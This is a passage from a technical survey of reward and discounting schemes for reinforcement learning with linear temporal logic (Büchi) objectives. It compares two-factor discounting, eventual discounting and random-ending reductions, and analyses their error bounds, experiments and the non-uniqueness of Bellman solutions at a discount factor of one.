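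V ≥ 1 / (1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) − n(1 − γ)).

In the limit, both terms containing n in this bound vanish and every accepting recurrent class has value 1, however rare its accepting visits are. Setting γ_B equal to γ brings the frequency effect back, because the bound then tends to 1/(1 + n).

Delay in reaching such a state lowers the policy's value. Let m be the average number of steps that successful runs take to reach an accepting state inside an accepting class. Even if all these steps count as waiting steps, the delay multiplies the value by at least γ^m. If p is the policy's satisfaction probability and v is the smallest value of any accepting state in such a class, the policy's value is at least p γ^m v. With γ = 0.99999, a delay of 100 steps lowers the value by about 0.1%.

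Early accepting visits can only push the value too high, so they matter for the upper bound. A failing run earns nothing after it enters a rejecting class. If it takes m′ steps on average to get there, it collects at most 1 − γ_B^m′ on average, even if every one of those steps is an accepting visit. Successful runs collect at most 1, so the value is at most

p + (1 − p)(1 − γ_B^m′).

Both bounds tend to p, which proves the theorem. The last step requires γ_B to tend to one, which the condition on the ratio does not guarantee. A constant γ_B = 0.5 satisfies the condition, but a policy with ten accepting visits followed by certain failure then has value 1 − 0.5¹⁰, about 0.999, for every γ. Bozkurt and colleagues let both factors tend to one in the proof but do not list this as an assumption of the theorem. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate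 Reward*, write the two limits separately, with γ tending to one for the runs that succeed and γ_B tending to one for the runs that fail.

Since a finite product has finitely many memoryless policies, the theorem also implies that a threshold discount factor exists. A later section discusses its size.

### The earlier examples with two factors

With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the values from the experiments of Bozkurt and colleagues, action A of the frequency example has the value

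(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ) = 0.01/0.0100099 ≈ 0.9990.

Action B still has value α, so the agent now chooses it only if α exceeds 0.9990, rather than about 0.5. When that choice is wrong, it lowers the satisfaction probability by less than 0.1 percentage points.

These two factors also solve the environment that combines delay, early visits and frequency, where no single γ works. The safe route with a 100-step delay has value 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the risky route. Ten accepting visits followed by failure have value 0.096, compared with 0.3 for the gamble. A has a higher value than B at α = 0.6.

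The table uses harder cases to show what each factor controls, with γ fixed at 0.99999 and γ_B varied. One is the policy that stays in accepting states but has a 1% chance per step of slipping into a dead end. Another is a loop that is followed with certainty but visits an accepting state only once every 1,000 steps.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | γ_B = 0.9 | γ_B = 0.99 | γ_B = 0.999 | γ_B = 0.9999 |
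|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 waiting steps, then an all-accepting loop | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Accepting every second step | 1 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| Accepting every 1,000th step | 1 | 0.918 | 0.504 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Ten accepting visits, then failure | 0 | 0.651 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Accepting at every step, 1% slip each time | 0 | 0.917 | 0.503 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

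At γ_B = 0.99, the slipping policy still has a higher value than a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.3. Raising γ_B to 0.999 fixes this, but it also lowers the value of the 1,000-step loop to 0.091, so the agent now prefers the gamble to the loop, which is certain to succeed.

The 1,000-step loop and the slipping policy have almost the same value in every column, although one always succeeds and the other always fails. The 999 waiting steps between visits multiply later rewards by 0.99999⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.9901, and a 1% risk of slipping multiplies expected later rewards by 0.99. The learner therefore cannot use value to distinguish a long wait from a small risk of permanent failure, and changing γ_B does not help, because it affects both policies in the same way. With 1,006 or more waiting steps between visits, the policy that always fails has the higher value at every γ_B.

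Moving γ closer to one helps. With γ = 0.999999 and γ_B = 0.999, the 1,000-step loop has value 0.50, the gamble 0.3, and the slipping policy 0.09, which is the correct order.

However, learning is slower, because the number of updates that guarantees an error below 1% rises tenfold, to about 4.6 million. Many states need fewer updates than this worst case. In a closed loop of accepting states, each update multiplies the error by γ_B, so 459 updates suffice at γ_B = 0.99. A higher γ_B would slow this convergence, which is a reason not to set it higher than the task requires.

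### Two grid-world studies

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme with Q-learning on two small grids. Their only change to the algorithm was to look up the reward and discount factor from the current product state at each update.

The first study is the safe-cell task described earlier, whose product has 80 states. Bozkurt and colleagues ran 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, each from a random starting state, and gradually lowered both the share of random actions and the learning rate from 1.0 to 0.001. The learned policy takes the detour that succeeds with probability 1. The learned values also approximate the satisfaction probabilities. In two cells the robot cannot avoid a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, so the best possible probability is 0.8, and the learned values were 0.79 and 0.81. The other estimates rounded to 1.00 or 0.00. Bozkurt and colleagues attribute the small errors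 to the variance of the return, which from those two cells is either about 1 or 0. They also repeated the training 100 times and plotted the average distance between estimated and true values against the number of episodes.

As with FG y, the frequency effect cannot arise in this study, so a single discount factor close to one would also rank these policies correctly. The study therefore does not test how using two factors differs from using one.

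In the second study, a robot must repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger without entering a danger zone. Next to the baby, the robot is only allowed to move left, and with probability 0.1 it hits the wall and wakes the baby. If the baby wakes, the robot must notify an adult before returning to the charger. The formula has six parts, and the product has 940 states. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. Bozkurt and colleagues show the learned movements for the four automaton states that the robot visited most and describe them as correct, but they report no satisfaction probability for the whole task. Neither study compares the scheme with another reward. The grid experiments are evidence that Q-learning can find good policies with these factors, but the argument for using two factors instead of one comes from the theorem.

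### Discounting as a chance of stopping

With the random endings in the 2018 scheme of Hahn and colleagues, the reward comes late and learning needs long episodes when ζ is close to one. In 2020, Hahn, Perez and colleagues removed this drawback in two steps in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* and arrived at nearly the same scheme as Bozkurt and colleagues.

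They first keep the random ending but give a reward of 1 at every accepting transition. Each of these transitions ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, so the probability of such an ending equals 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions. The expected total reward therefore ranks policies in the same order as the 2018 scheme, and the agent gets its first reward much sooner. But the total varies a lot from run to run. With ζ = 0.99, a policy that satisfies the task with certainty collects 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 100.

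To remove this randomness, they replace the ending by its probability. After i accepting transitions, a run would still be going with probability ζ^i, so the next accepting transition gives a reward of ζ^i and the run continues. A run with n accepting transitions has a total reward of (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ). Apart from the constant factor 1 − ζ, this is the return that Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme would give if it did not discount in non-accepting states.

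The scheme so far has one parameter, ζ, which Hahn and colleagues presented in a January 2020 note as an improvement on the scheme with two. The longer article adds that Q-learning has its own discount factor γ, which applies at every step and makes the updates converge. The combined factor is then ζγ at accepting transitions and γ elsewhere, so anyone who uses Q-learning this way still has to choose two parameters. Setting γ_B = ζγ gives the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, with rewards on transitions instead of states. For example, if γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, ζ is about 0.99001.

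Hahn and colleagues use ζ to make the reward faithful, meaning that a policy with maximal reward also has maximal satisfaction probability, and use γ only to make learning converge. They conclude that γ should depend on γ_B, whereas Bozkurt and colleagues make γ_B depend on γ. Hahn and colleagues' order suits a designer better because the task determines how many early accepting visits a failing run can make, and hence γ_B. The designer then has to set γ close enough to one that waiting between visits reduces the reward only slightly. Hahn and colleagues add that in Q-learning the learning rate must go to zero before γ goes to one.

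Random stopping also gives the value in Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme an exact meaning for every pair of discount factors. Suppose a run stops with probability 1 − γ_B at each accepting state and 1 − γ at every other state. The probability that it is still going at step t is the product of the earlier discount factors, and the reward in an accepting state equals the probability of stopping there, so the value is the probability that the run stops in an accepting state. Waiting lowers the value because the run may stop during the wait, so 999 waiting steps at γ = 0.99999 lower it as much as a real 1% risk.

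Hahn and colleagues compared the 2018 scheme, the total reward, the discounted version and the single-discount reward on 11 models whose products have between 8 and 462 states. They used γ = 0.99999 throughout and varied ζ, the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the number and length of episodes, for 207,900 training runs in total. They kept the settings in which the learned value of the starting state was within 5% of the highest, then used a model checker to compute the probability that the learned policies satisfy the objective.

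On two of the 11 models, the fastest setting of the discounted version that passed the value test gave a policy whose satisfaction probability was more than 1% below the maximum. This happened on six models with the 2018 scheme and on seven with the total reward. On a windy grid with random gusts, the fastest setting that passed both tests took 4.28 seconds with the discounted version, 52.28 with the 2018 scheme, 56.57 with the total reward and 67.55 with the single-discount reward. The 2018 scheme was somewhat faster on several other models. Each setting had only three training runs, so small differences in time mean little.

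The single-discount reward never failed the model checker's test, although it is the only one of the four rewards known to be wrong. In one of the models, the frequency example with α = 0.9, the gamble has the higher score at γ = 0.99999, but the learned policy took the certain option. Hahn and colleagues infer that Q-learning had not converged to the policy with the highest reward. The learned policy was correct only because training was unfinished, and a longer run could have made it wrong. Checking only the learned policy can therefore make a faulty reward look sound.

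### Use in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Xuan and Wang described the two-factor reward as widely used and noted that several later works set γ to exactly one. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) set both factors below one in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*. They keep the 2020 reward and the same condition on the ratio, and write β for γ_B.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin address a problem that remains with two discount factors, the rarity of rewards. In a task where a cart must swing a pole through a sequence of positions, the automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition earns a reward. They therefore replace the true-or-false labels with probabilities that change smoothly with the robot's position. The automaton then occupies several states at once with different weights, and the reward and discount factor are averages with those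 weights. With a simulator that can compute derivatives, the learner can find which way to adjust its actions even before it has earned a full reward. On the cart task, the algorithms that used these derivatives reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. All runs of SAC and one run of PPO, both standard algorithms, learned nothing useful in 100 million steps.

Smooth labels can cause large errors when γ is close to one, however. Suppose the task is to visit a region infinitely often, and the robot stands forever just outside it, where the smooth label gives a probability of 0.1 of being inside. The true return is 0. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the smooth version gives a reward of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per step and discounts by 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.99999 = 0.998991, so its return is about 0.991. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin state a theorem that bounds the gap between the two returns, but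 its bound here is 0.909, which is smaller than the actual gap, so the theorem does not seem to hold in general. The scheme gives almost full credit to rare accepting visits, as the frequency example requires, but it does the same when the labels assign a small probability to visits that never happen. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin remark that the labels round to exactly 0 or 1 far enough from a boundary, which removes the error there. The error remains near a boundary, and their experiments use the smooth returns as proxies for satisfaction probabilities.

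Work outside this area still usually uses a single discount factor. *AdaGamma* (2026), which learns a discount factor that varies by state, describes most deep reinforcement learning methods as using one fixed value in every state. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) defines its environment with a single γ < 1 and lists the expected discounted return and the satisfaction probability as separate objectives.

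Varying the discount from state to state does not in itself hinder learning. *AdaGamma* proves that the updates remain a contraction for any fixed, suitably bounded state-dependent discount in a finite model. Its main difficulty is that a learner that tunes its own discount can shrink its prediction errors by lowering the discount, without predicting any better. In the two-factor scheme, the automaton fixes the discount in every state, so the learner cannot do this.

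## Discounting only at accepting visits

Waiting between accepting visits is cheap in the two-factor scheme, but it is not free. For this reason the scheme gives nearly the same value to a loop that always succeeds but is accepting only every 1,000 steps and to a policy with a 1% risk of permanent failure at each step. Voloshin and colleagues remove the cost of waiting altogether. Under their rule, which they call eventual discounting, the agent receives a reward of 1 in every accepting state of the product, and only steps spent in accepting states shrink the rewards that come later. In the notation of the two-factor scheme, γ equals 1 and γ_B is below 1. (Their paper writes γ for γ_B.)

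Each reward is multiplied by γ_B once for every earlier accepting visit. A run that visits accepting states only at steps 0, 3 and 4 therefore collects 1 + γ_B + γ_B², as does a run that visits them only at steps 0, 300 and 40,000.

### What the value measures

The return depends only on K, the number of accepting visits in the whole run. Multiplied by 1 − γ_B, it becomes the scaled return 1 − γ_B^K, as in the earlier calculation with free waiting. The scaled return is exactly 1 for a run that satisfies the Büchi condition, because K is then infinite, and below 1 for a run that fails. Averaging over the runs of a policy with satisfaction probability p gives

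scaled value = p + (1 − p) · E[1 − γ_B^K | the run fails].

The last term is the excess that failing runs contribute. It cannot be negative, so the scaled value is never below the satisfaction probability.

Every satisfying run has a scaled return of 1, however long it takes to reach an accepting state or to return to one, so delay and frequency no longer cause errors. Accepting visits before failure still do, and they account for the whole excess.

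In the frequency example, the certain action now has value 1 and the gamble has value α, so the agent chooses correctly for every α below 1 and every γ_B. The 1,000-step loop also has value 1 at every γ_B. The policy with a 1% risk per step never waits, so its values are the same as under the two-factor scheme. Raising γ_B therefore still lowers the value of the policy that fails, but no longer lowers the value of the loop.

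The policy that makes ten accepting visits and then always fails also keeps its value, which is 0.096 at γ_B = 0.99. An agent with this γ_B would prefer it to a gamble that succeeds with probability 0.05. The gamble has the higher value only when γ_B¹⁰ exceeds 0.95, so γ_B must be above about 0.9949.

### How much satisfaction probability the agent can lose

Voloshin and colleagues bound the error in terms of O, the expected number of accepting visits on a policy's failing runs. Their lemma states that the scaled value differs from the satisfaction probability by at most log(1/γ_B) · O, where log is the natural logarithm. Since γ_B^K = e^(−K log(1/γ_B)), the inequality e^(−x) ≥ 1 − x implies that 1 − γ_B^K is at most K log(1/γ_B), where K is the number of accepting visits on a failing run. Averaging K over the failing runs gives O. The excess is also multiplied by the probability of failure,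 1 − p, but the lemma omits this factor because it is at most 1.

The theorem compares the policy that maximises the value with the best policy for the task. It states that

(highest satisfaction probability) − (satisfaction probability of the value-maximising policy) ≤ 2 log(1/γ_B) · sup O,

where sup O is the largest O of any policy the agent could choose. To prove it, they start from the satisfaction probability of the best policy and move to its scaled value, which costs one application of the lemma. They then move to the scaled value of the maximising policy, which costs nothing because that value is at least as high. Moving from there to its satisfaction probability costs the lemma a second time.

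If no policy makes more than ten accepting visits on average before failing, the loss is at most 0.201 at γ_B = 0.99 and at most 0.020 at γ_B = 0.999. Unlike the limit theorem of Bozkurt and colleagues, this bound holds at every γ_B below one, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − γ_B.

The bound is also loose. The scaled value is never below the satisfaction probability, so the first step of the proof adds no error and the factor of 2 can be dropped. The loss is at most the amount by which the maximising policy's scaled value exceeds its satisfaction probability. If that policy makes ten accepting visits and then fails, this excess is 0.096 at γ_B = 0.99, less than half of 0.201.

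Leaving out the factor 1 − p can matter far more. For example, if a policy succeeds 99% of the time and otherwise fails after 100 accepting visits, its excess at γ_B = 0.99 is 0.01 × 0.634, or about 0.006. The lemma's bound is 1.005, which is uninformative because the excess can't be greater than 1. A designer who sets γ_B from the theorem may therefore choose a value much closer to one than the task requires.

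### When the bound is infinite

The theorem is useful only if sup O is finite. In a finite product, O is finite for every memoryless policy, because failing runs make accepting visits only before they enter a rejecting class. There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so O has a maximum m over them, and the loss is at most 2m log(1/γ_B).

The restriction to deterministic policies is necessary. Suppose an agent in an accepting state can stay there or move to a dead end, and it leaves with a small probability at each step. It always fails eventually, but its expected number of visits before failing grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. The supremum over randomised policies is therefore infinite, even in an environment with two states. The restriction does not lower the highest achievable value, because in a finite product some deterministic policy attains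 it, and here that policy is to stay.

The problem can occur in continuous environments. In the alternating task, there may be policies that circle between yellow and red for arbitrarily many rounds before touching blue. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge this and remark that nobody could tell such policies from optimal ones within any realistic time. They suggest the theorem may still be useful if the set of policies is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the transition probabilities vary continuously, but leave the conditions to future work.

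A small example suggests that these two conditions are not enough for memoryless policies. In a waiting state, the agent picks a number ε between 0 and 1/2. It then moves to an accepting state with probability ε, falls into a dead end with probability ε², and otherwise stays where it is. The accepting state always leads back to the waiting state. For any fixed ε above 0, the agent falls into the dead end eventually, after 1/ε accepting visits on average. With ε = 0 it never moves. Every memoryless policy therefore fails, but the scaled value is

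(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B + ε),

which is as close to 1 as one likes for small ε. If the agent could instead take a gamble at the start that succeeds with probability 0.3, it would reject the gamble at every γ_B. At γ_B = 0.99 the choice ε = 0.01 already has value 0.5, and that policy fails after only 100 visits on average, which an observer would notice. (An agent that lowered ε after each visit could succeed with positive probability, but a memoryless policy cannot do that.)

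Voloshin and colleagues also argue that computers work with finite precision, so the number of policies is finite in practice and the finite bound applies. But m may then be so large that the bound requires a γ_B closer to one than the same computer can represent.

### The same value from random endings

Hahn and colleagues published a scheme in 2018 that leads to the same values by ending the run at random on accepting transitions. It adds a state t to the product and changes only the accepting transitions. Each of these now leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, and the scheme multiplies the probabilities of its original destinations by ζ. With ζ = 0.99, an accepting transition that led to x with probability 0.8 and to y with probability 0.2 now leads to t with probability 0.01, to x with 0.792 and to y with 0.198. The agent maximises the probability of reaching t, so a reward of 1 on arrival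 in t and 0 everywhere else is enough.

A run that would make K accepting transitions in the original product reaches t with probability 1 − ζ^K. With ζ = γ_B, this equals the scaled return under eventual discounting if accepting visits are counted on transitions instead of states, so each policy has the same value under both schemes. The reduction replaces the Büchi condition, which concerns an infinite run, with reaching a single state, and the learner never has to work out which parts of the product it can stay in while visiting accepting states forever. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) gives this as the reason the reduction suits learning without a model of the environment.

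Hahn and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching t is 1 from any accepting recurrent class, 0 from any rejecting one, and 1 from a given state only if the run cannot reach a rejecting class from there. So if some policy satisfies the task with certainty, its value is 1, and any policy that might fail has a lower value. The value-maximising policy is then correct at every ζ, however small, which does not follow from the bound of Voloshin and colleagues.

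At ζ = 0.5, for example, the policy that makes ten accepting visits and then fails has value 0.9990, and a policy that always succeeds has value 1. These values rank the policies correctly, but a learner that estimates values from samples would struggle to detect a difference of 0.001, as the "deferred" experiment showed. A γ_B close to one is therefore useful even for tasks where the theory doesn't require it.

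For tasks that no policy can satisfy with certainty, the 2018 proof bounds the excess by (1 − ζ) · f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters a recurrent class. The factor 1 − ζ is slightly smaller than log(1/ζ), but f also counts visits on successful runs, which do not contribute to the excess. Hahn and colleagues use the bound to show that, above some threshold for ζ, every value-maximising policy also maximises the satisfaction probability.

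Voloshin and colleagues present their finite-γ guarantee as an advance over the schemes of Bozkurt and colleagues and of Mingyu Cai and co-authors, whose guarantees hold in the limit. Their 2023 paper does not cite the random-ending work, which already contained an explicit bound of this kind for finite environments. The January 2020 note by Hahn and colleagues contains the same objective, with ζ in place of γ_B, about three years before it was named eventual discounting. The 2023 paper adds a bound that covers any set of policies, including those for continuous environments, and a method for learning from sparse rewards.

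### Experiments with counterfactual replay

An agent under eventual discounting gets no reward until it completes everything the automaton requires. In the alternating task, it has to find yellow and then red by chance, without touching blue, before it learns anything. Voloshin and colleagues reduce this difficulty by using the automaton's transitions, which are all known because the designer built it.

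If the dot moves from one position to another while the automaton is waiting for yellow, it would have moved the same way had the automaton been waiting for red. The learner can therefore store the real step and a copy for every other automaton state, with the next automaton state and reward that would have followed in that state. The alternating task has four automaton states, so one real step gives four pieces of experience. The learner also stores every jump transition, since jumps leave the environment unchanged. If the dot reaches red by chance, the learner thus learns that red is worth reaching after yellow, even if the dot has never visited yellow. This method is called LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay.

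Q-learning can learn from separate steps, but policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO need the total reward from each step onward, so the learner has to reconstruct whole runs. It replays the recorded movements from each possible starting state of the automaton and, where jumps are available, with jumps at each possible moment.

They tested the method in seven settings, with ten random seeds each.

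| Environment | Task | Dynamics | Algorithm | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, a 10 × 10 grid | Alternate between yellow and blue, avoid red | Deterministic | Q-learning | 100 |
| Pacman, a 5 × 8 grid | Reach the food, never meet the ghost | Random ghost | Q-learning | 100 |
| Flatworld, five actions | FG y | Deterministic | Q-learning | 20 |
| Flatworld, five actions | Alternate between yellow and red, avoid blue | Deterministic | Q-learning | 50 |
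| Flatworld, continuous actions | FG y | Deterministic | PPO | 20 |
| Flatworld, continuous actions | Alternate between yellow and red, avoid blue | Deterministic | PPO | 50 |
| Carlo, a driving simulator | Pass two zones in turn forever without crashing | Deterministic | PPO | 500 |

The experiments compared learning with and without the counterfactual data in each setting. The learning curves were clearly better with the data in every setting except Carlo, and in plots, the final policies' paths appear to complete the tasks. The baseline also used eventual discounting, so the comparison shows the benefit of the extra data but doesn't test the discounting rule.

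They also did not measure satisfaction probabilities, which they describe as an open problem except when states and actions are finite. But Minecraft and Pacman are finite, so a model checker could have computed the probability there, as in the experiments of Hahn and colleagues. In Flatworld, episodes for the FG y task last 20 steps, so the learner never observes whether the dot would leave yellow on step 21.

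Even if the experiments had varied the discounting, these settings could not have revealed much about it. The frequency effect requires uncertain outcomes, and the environment is deterministic in six of the seven settings. In those six, a fixed course of action either succeeds or fails, and a single discount factor close enough to one would generally rank the successful course higher. Pacman involves chance, but once the agent has the food, the automaton stays in its accepting state until the ghost catches the agent. All successful runs then earn rewards equally often, as with FG y.

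### Later systems

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) use eventual discounting in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* and report that it is hard to learn from. Their agent has an LTL task and an ordinary reward, such as bonus regions scattered over the plane. It maximises the ordinary return plus λ times the eventually discounted value. They prove that if λ is large enough, any policy that maximises this sum also has the highest task value, provided there is a gap in task value between the best policies and all others.

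In practice the agent tended to collect the ordinary reward and ignore the task. With counterfactual replay and the plain reward at accepting states, the learned policies made 0.0 accepting visits per run in all three test environments. Without the ordinary reward, they made 0.8, 0.0 and 0.6 visits per run.

Their remedy, CyclER, keeps the discounting rule but rewards partial progress. It lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state, finds the one on which the agent got furthest, and gives a reward of 1/n for each new transition along it, where n is the length of the path. With CyclER, the agent made 2.0, 1.8 and 2.6 accepting visits per run in the same environments. The added rewards raise the excess only slightly. Since the agent receives at most 1 between two accepting visits, a failing run with k visits earns no more than k + 1 visits would earn under the plain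 reward. The result also depended on λ, with no accepting visits in Flatworld at λ = 100 and 2.0 per run at λ = 300.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains one policy to follow many formulas, including ones it did not see in training. It extends the theorem of Voloshin and colleagues to this case by averaging over the formulas. Its version counts the current visit in the exponent, which multiplies every value by γ_B. A policy that succeeds with certainty then has a scaled value of γ_B instead of 1, so the restated lemma is off by 1 − γ_B. The ranking of policies does not change, so the bound on the loss is unaffected.

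They nevertheless decided against eventual discounting for their own system because it ignores speed. For the task F a, all policies that eventually reach a have the same value, whether reaching it takes ten steps or ten million. They prefer a policy that finishes sooner, even if its satisfaction probability is slightly lower, so they discount every step.

The reduction need not be slight, however. Their agent trains on finite sequences of subgoals, with a reward of 1 at the end, and a task that goes on forever becomes a fixed number of rounds. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the sequence has ten rounds. A certain loop with rounds of 20 steps is then worth 0.99²⁰⁰, about 0.13, and a loop with rounds of 10 steps is worth 0.37 if it succeeds. The agent would choose the faster loop even if it got stuck 60% of the time. (Violating a condition costs the agent 1, so the training does discourage failures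 of that kind.)

On 16 finite tasks, Jackermeier and Abate's policies succeeded in 86% to 100% of episodes and usually needed fewer steps than two earlier systems. For tasks that go on forever, they report the average number of accepting visits per episode. On one such task in a grid of letters, the average was 17.8, against 6.7 for an earlier system. Unlike the satisfaction probability, this average measures how often the agent completes a round. They explain how their system could use eventual discounting, with a marker for each step that leads to an accepting state, but leave testing this to future work.

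The 2026 work *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* counts accepting visits and lets the reward at an accepting state depend on the count. A designer could then give small rewards for early visits, which are the ones failing runs make, and larger rewards for later ones. Under an additional assumption, the paper proves that there are values of the largest reward and the discount factor for which the policy with the highest return also maximises the probability of satisfying the Büchi condition.

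None of these systems comes with an experiment that changes only the discounting rule, and nobody appears to have published one in 2025 or 2026. The closest is still the 2020 comparison on 11 models by Hahn and colleagues, described in the previous section. Their Q-learning kept γ slightly below one, so waiting reduced the return slightly. This answers part of the objection about speed, because among policies with equal satisfaction probabilities and equal numbers of accepting visits on failing runs, a γ just below one favours the faster one.

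## Why a discount factor of exactly one can mislead learning

Eventual discounting gives every satisfying run the same return, but a learner still has to find the values that follow from it. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the Bellman equation for this. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 − γ_B at accepting states, the equation is

V(s) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B × (average of V over the next states) if s is accepting, and

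V(s) = average of V over the next states otherwise.

If two guesses at V differ by at most d, then after one update they differ by at most γ_B d in accepting states, but they may still differ by d everywhere else. A single update is therefore no longer a contraction, so the earlier proof that the equation has only one solution fails. The expected return still solves the equation, but other solutions can exist, and a learner may converge to one of them.

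### A dead end can keep any value

Xuan and colleagues show the consequence with three states. In the starting state s₁, one action leads to s₂, which is accepting, and the other leads to s₃, which is not. Both s₂ and s₃ lead back to themselves forever, so the first action satisfies the task with certainty and the second never does. The equations for the two loops are

V(s₂) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V(s₂) and V(s₃) = V(s₃).

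The first equation has the single solution V(s₂) = 1, but any value of V(s₃) satisfies the second. If a learner starts with V(s₃) = 2, updates never change it, and the action that always fails looks twice as good as the one that always succeeds.

True values lie between 0 and 1, but capping the estimates at 1 does not remove the problem. If the good action succeeded with probability 0.6 instead of 1, any incorrect estimate between 0.6 and 1 at s₃ would still make the agent choose the dead end.

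When γ = 1, the value 1 in every state solves the Bellman equation for every environment and policy. In accepting states the right-hand side is 1 − γ_B + γ_B = 1, and elsewhere it is an average of ones. A learner that starts with these values never changes its estimates, even if all its runs fail. High initial estimates are a common way to make an agent try every action, since an action's estimate normally falls when it yields less than estimated, and the agent then tries others. This does not work if γ = 1 and every estimate starts at 1.

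The problem arises when the learner updates a state's value using its estimate of the next state's value. An algorithm that instead averaged the rewards it collected would give s₃ the value 0, because no run earns a reward there.

The reward structure in the recent paper *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* still allows any discount factor up to and including one. The difficulty also arises outside temporal logic. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) argues that extra solutions to the Bellman equation are common in control problems, and that the set of solutions can grow exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

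### Fixing the rejecting classes at zero

Xuan and colleagues proved exactly when the expected return of a fixed policy is the only solution to the Bellman equation. If γ is below one, it always is. If γ is one, it is the only solution provided that every state in a rejecting recurrent class has the value 0, its true value.

They prove this with matrices, but it also follows from tracking the largest error. For any solution that meets the condition, let D be its largest error, in any state, relative to the expected return. If a state with error D is non-accepting, its error is the average of the errors in the next states. None of those exceeds D, so they must all equal D. The same argument applies to each next state that is non-accepting. But from every state some path leads either to an accepting state, where the error is at most γ_B D, or into a rejecting class, where it is 0. Both are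 less than D unless D is 0, so D must be 0.

Without the condition, each rejecting class can take any constant value c, because the average of equal numbers is that same number. A nonzero c also changes the value of every state from which a run can reach the class. If a run from some state enters the class with probability q and makes no accepting visits on the way, that state's value is too high by cq. When c = 1, the error exactly offsets the value lost to failure, which is why the all-ones solution exists. A policy that cannot fail from any state has no rejecting classes, so the only solution is 1 everywhere.

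### Random starting values and neural networks

With a discount factor of one and no reward, Q-learning moves its estimate for each action towards the largest estimate in the next state. Suppose a dead end has four actions that all lead back to it. The updates move the four estimates towards the largest of them, which never changes. If the estimates start as random numbers between 0 and 1, all four converge to the largest starting value, which is 0.8 on average, although the correct value is 0.

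With a table of values, starting every entry at zero satisfies the condition for a fixed policy, because an average of zeros is zero. The same researchers later compared starting values on a product with 1,040 states, of which only four formed a rejecting class. With γ_B = 0.99999, updates that started from zero came within 0.0079 of the satisfaction probability in every state. The researchers report errors of about 3.2 when the updates started from 0.1 everywhere and 16.8 when they started from random values between 0 and 1. They describe these figures as the largest error in any state, but that error cannot exceed 1, because updates that start between 0 and 1 stay in that range. The figures look like square roots of summed squared errors, since an error of about 0.1 in most of the 1,040 states would give roughly 3. If so, the four rejecting states caused errors in almost every state.

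A neural network computes the values of all states from shared parameters, so training on one state also changes the values of others. On the same product, with γ_B = 0.999, the researchers trained a small network in three ways to evaluate a fixed policy. One started with ordinary random parameters, and another started with outputs close to zero. The third left the four rejecting states out of training and used 0 as their value in updates. The training loss, which measures how far the outputs are from satisfying the Bellman equation, fell below 0.00001 in all three, but only the third network's values were close to the true ones. In the second, the values of the rejecting states rose quickly from zero and stayed too high.

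A wrong solution fits the equation as well as the right one, so a learner cannot detect the mistake from the loss. The third setup also depends on a list of the rejecting states, which the researchers obtained by searching the graph of the Markov chain. A learner that does not know the transitions has no such list.

### Evaluating a fixed policy from zero

Starting from zero leaves only one solution to converge to, but this alone does not prove convergence. In 2024, Xuan and Wang proved that the updates converge for a fixed policy and a table of values. A single update may not reduce the largest error, but enough updates in a row always do.

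In their three-state example, state a is accepting and leads to b, b leads back to a, and c leads to b. All three true values are 1, so the errors start at 1. With γ_B = 0.99, they change as follows.

| Updates | Error in a (accepting) | Error in b | Error in c | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9801 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

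Only state a has a discount factor below one, so the first update reduces the error only there. The smaller error passes to b at the second update and from b to c at the third. The largest error doesn't fall until that third update.

In general, let n′ be the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting classes, and let ε be the smallest positive transition probability. From any of these n′ states, some path of at most n′ steps leads out of the set, and the run follows it with probability at least εⁿ′. It then either reaches an accepting state, where the next step brings a discount, or enters a rejecting class, where the error is zero. So n′ + 1 updates multiply the largest error by at most 1 − (1 − γ_B)εⁿ′. After k updates, the error is at most

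(1 − (1 − γ_B)εⁿ′)^m × (largest true value),

where m is k/(n′ + 1), rounded down.

With γ_B = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and n′ = 3, the error is multiplied by 1 − 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.99999 every four updates. Reducing it to 1% of the largest value takes about 460,500 rounds of four updates, or about 1.8 million sweeps through the table, for a policy with only three waiting states.

This bound is a worst case, and the actual number of sweeps depends on how the three states are connected. Suppose the run must pass through all three between accepting visits, advancing with probability 0.1 at each step. If it stays in place when it fails to advance, a round from one accepting visit to the next takes 31 steps on average, and about 14,000 sweeps are enough. If it falls back to the first waiting state, a round takes about 1,111 steps, and the number of sweeps rises to roughly 510,000. If all transitions are certain,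 the bound itself falls to about 1,800 sweeps.

### When the policy changes

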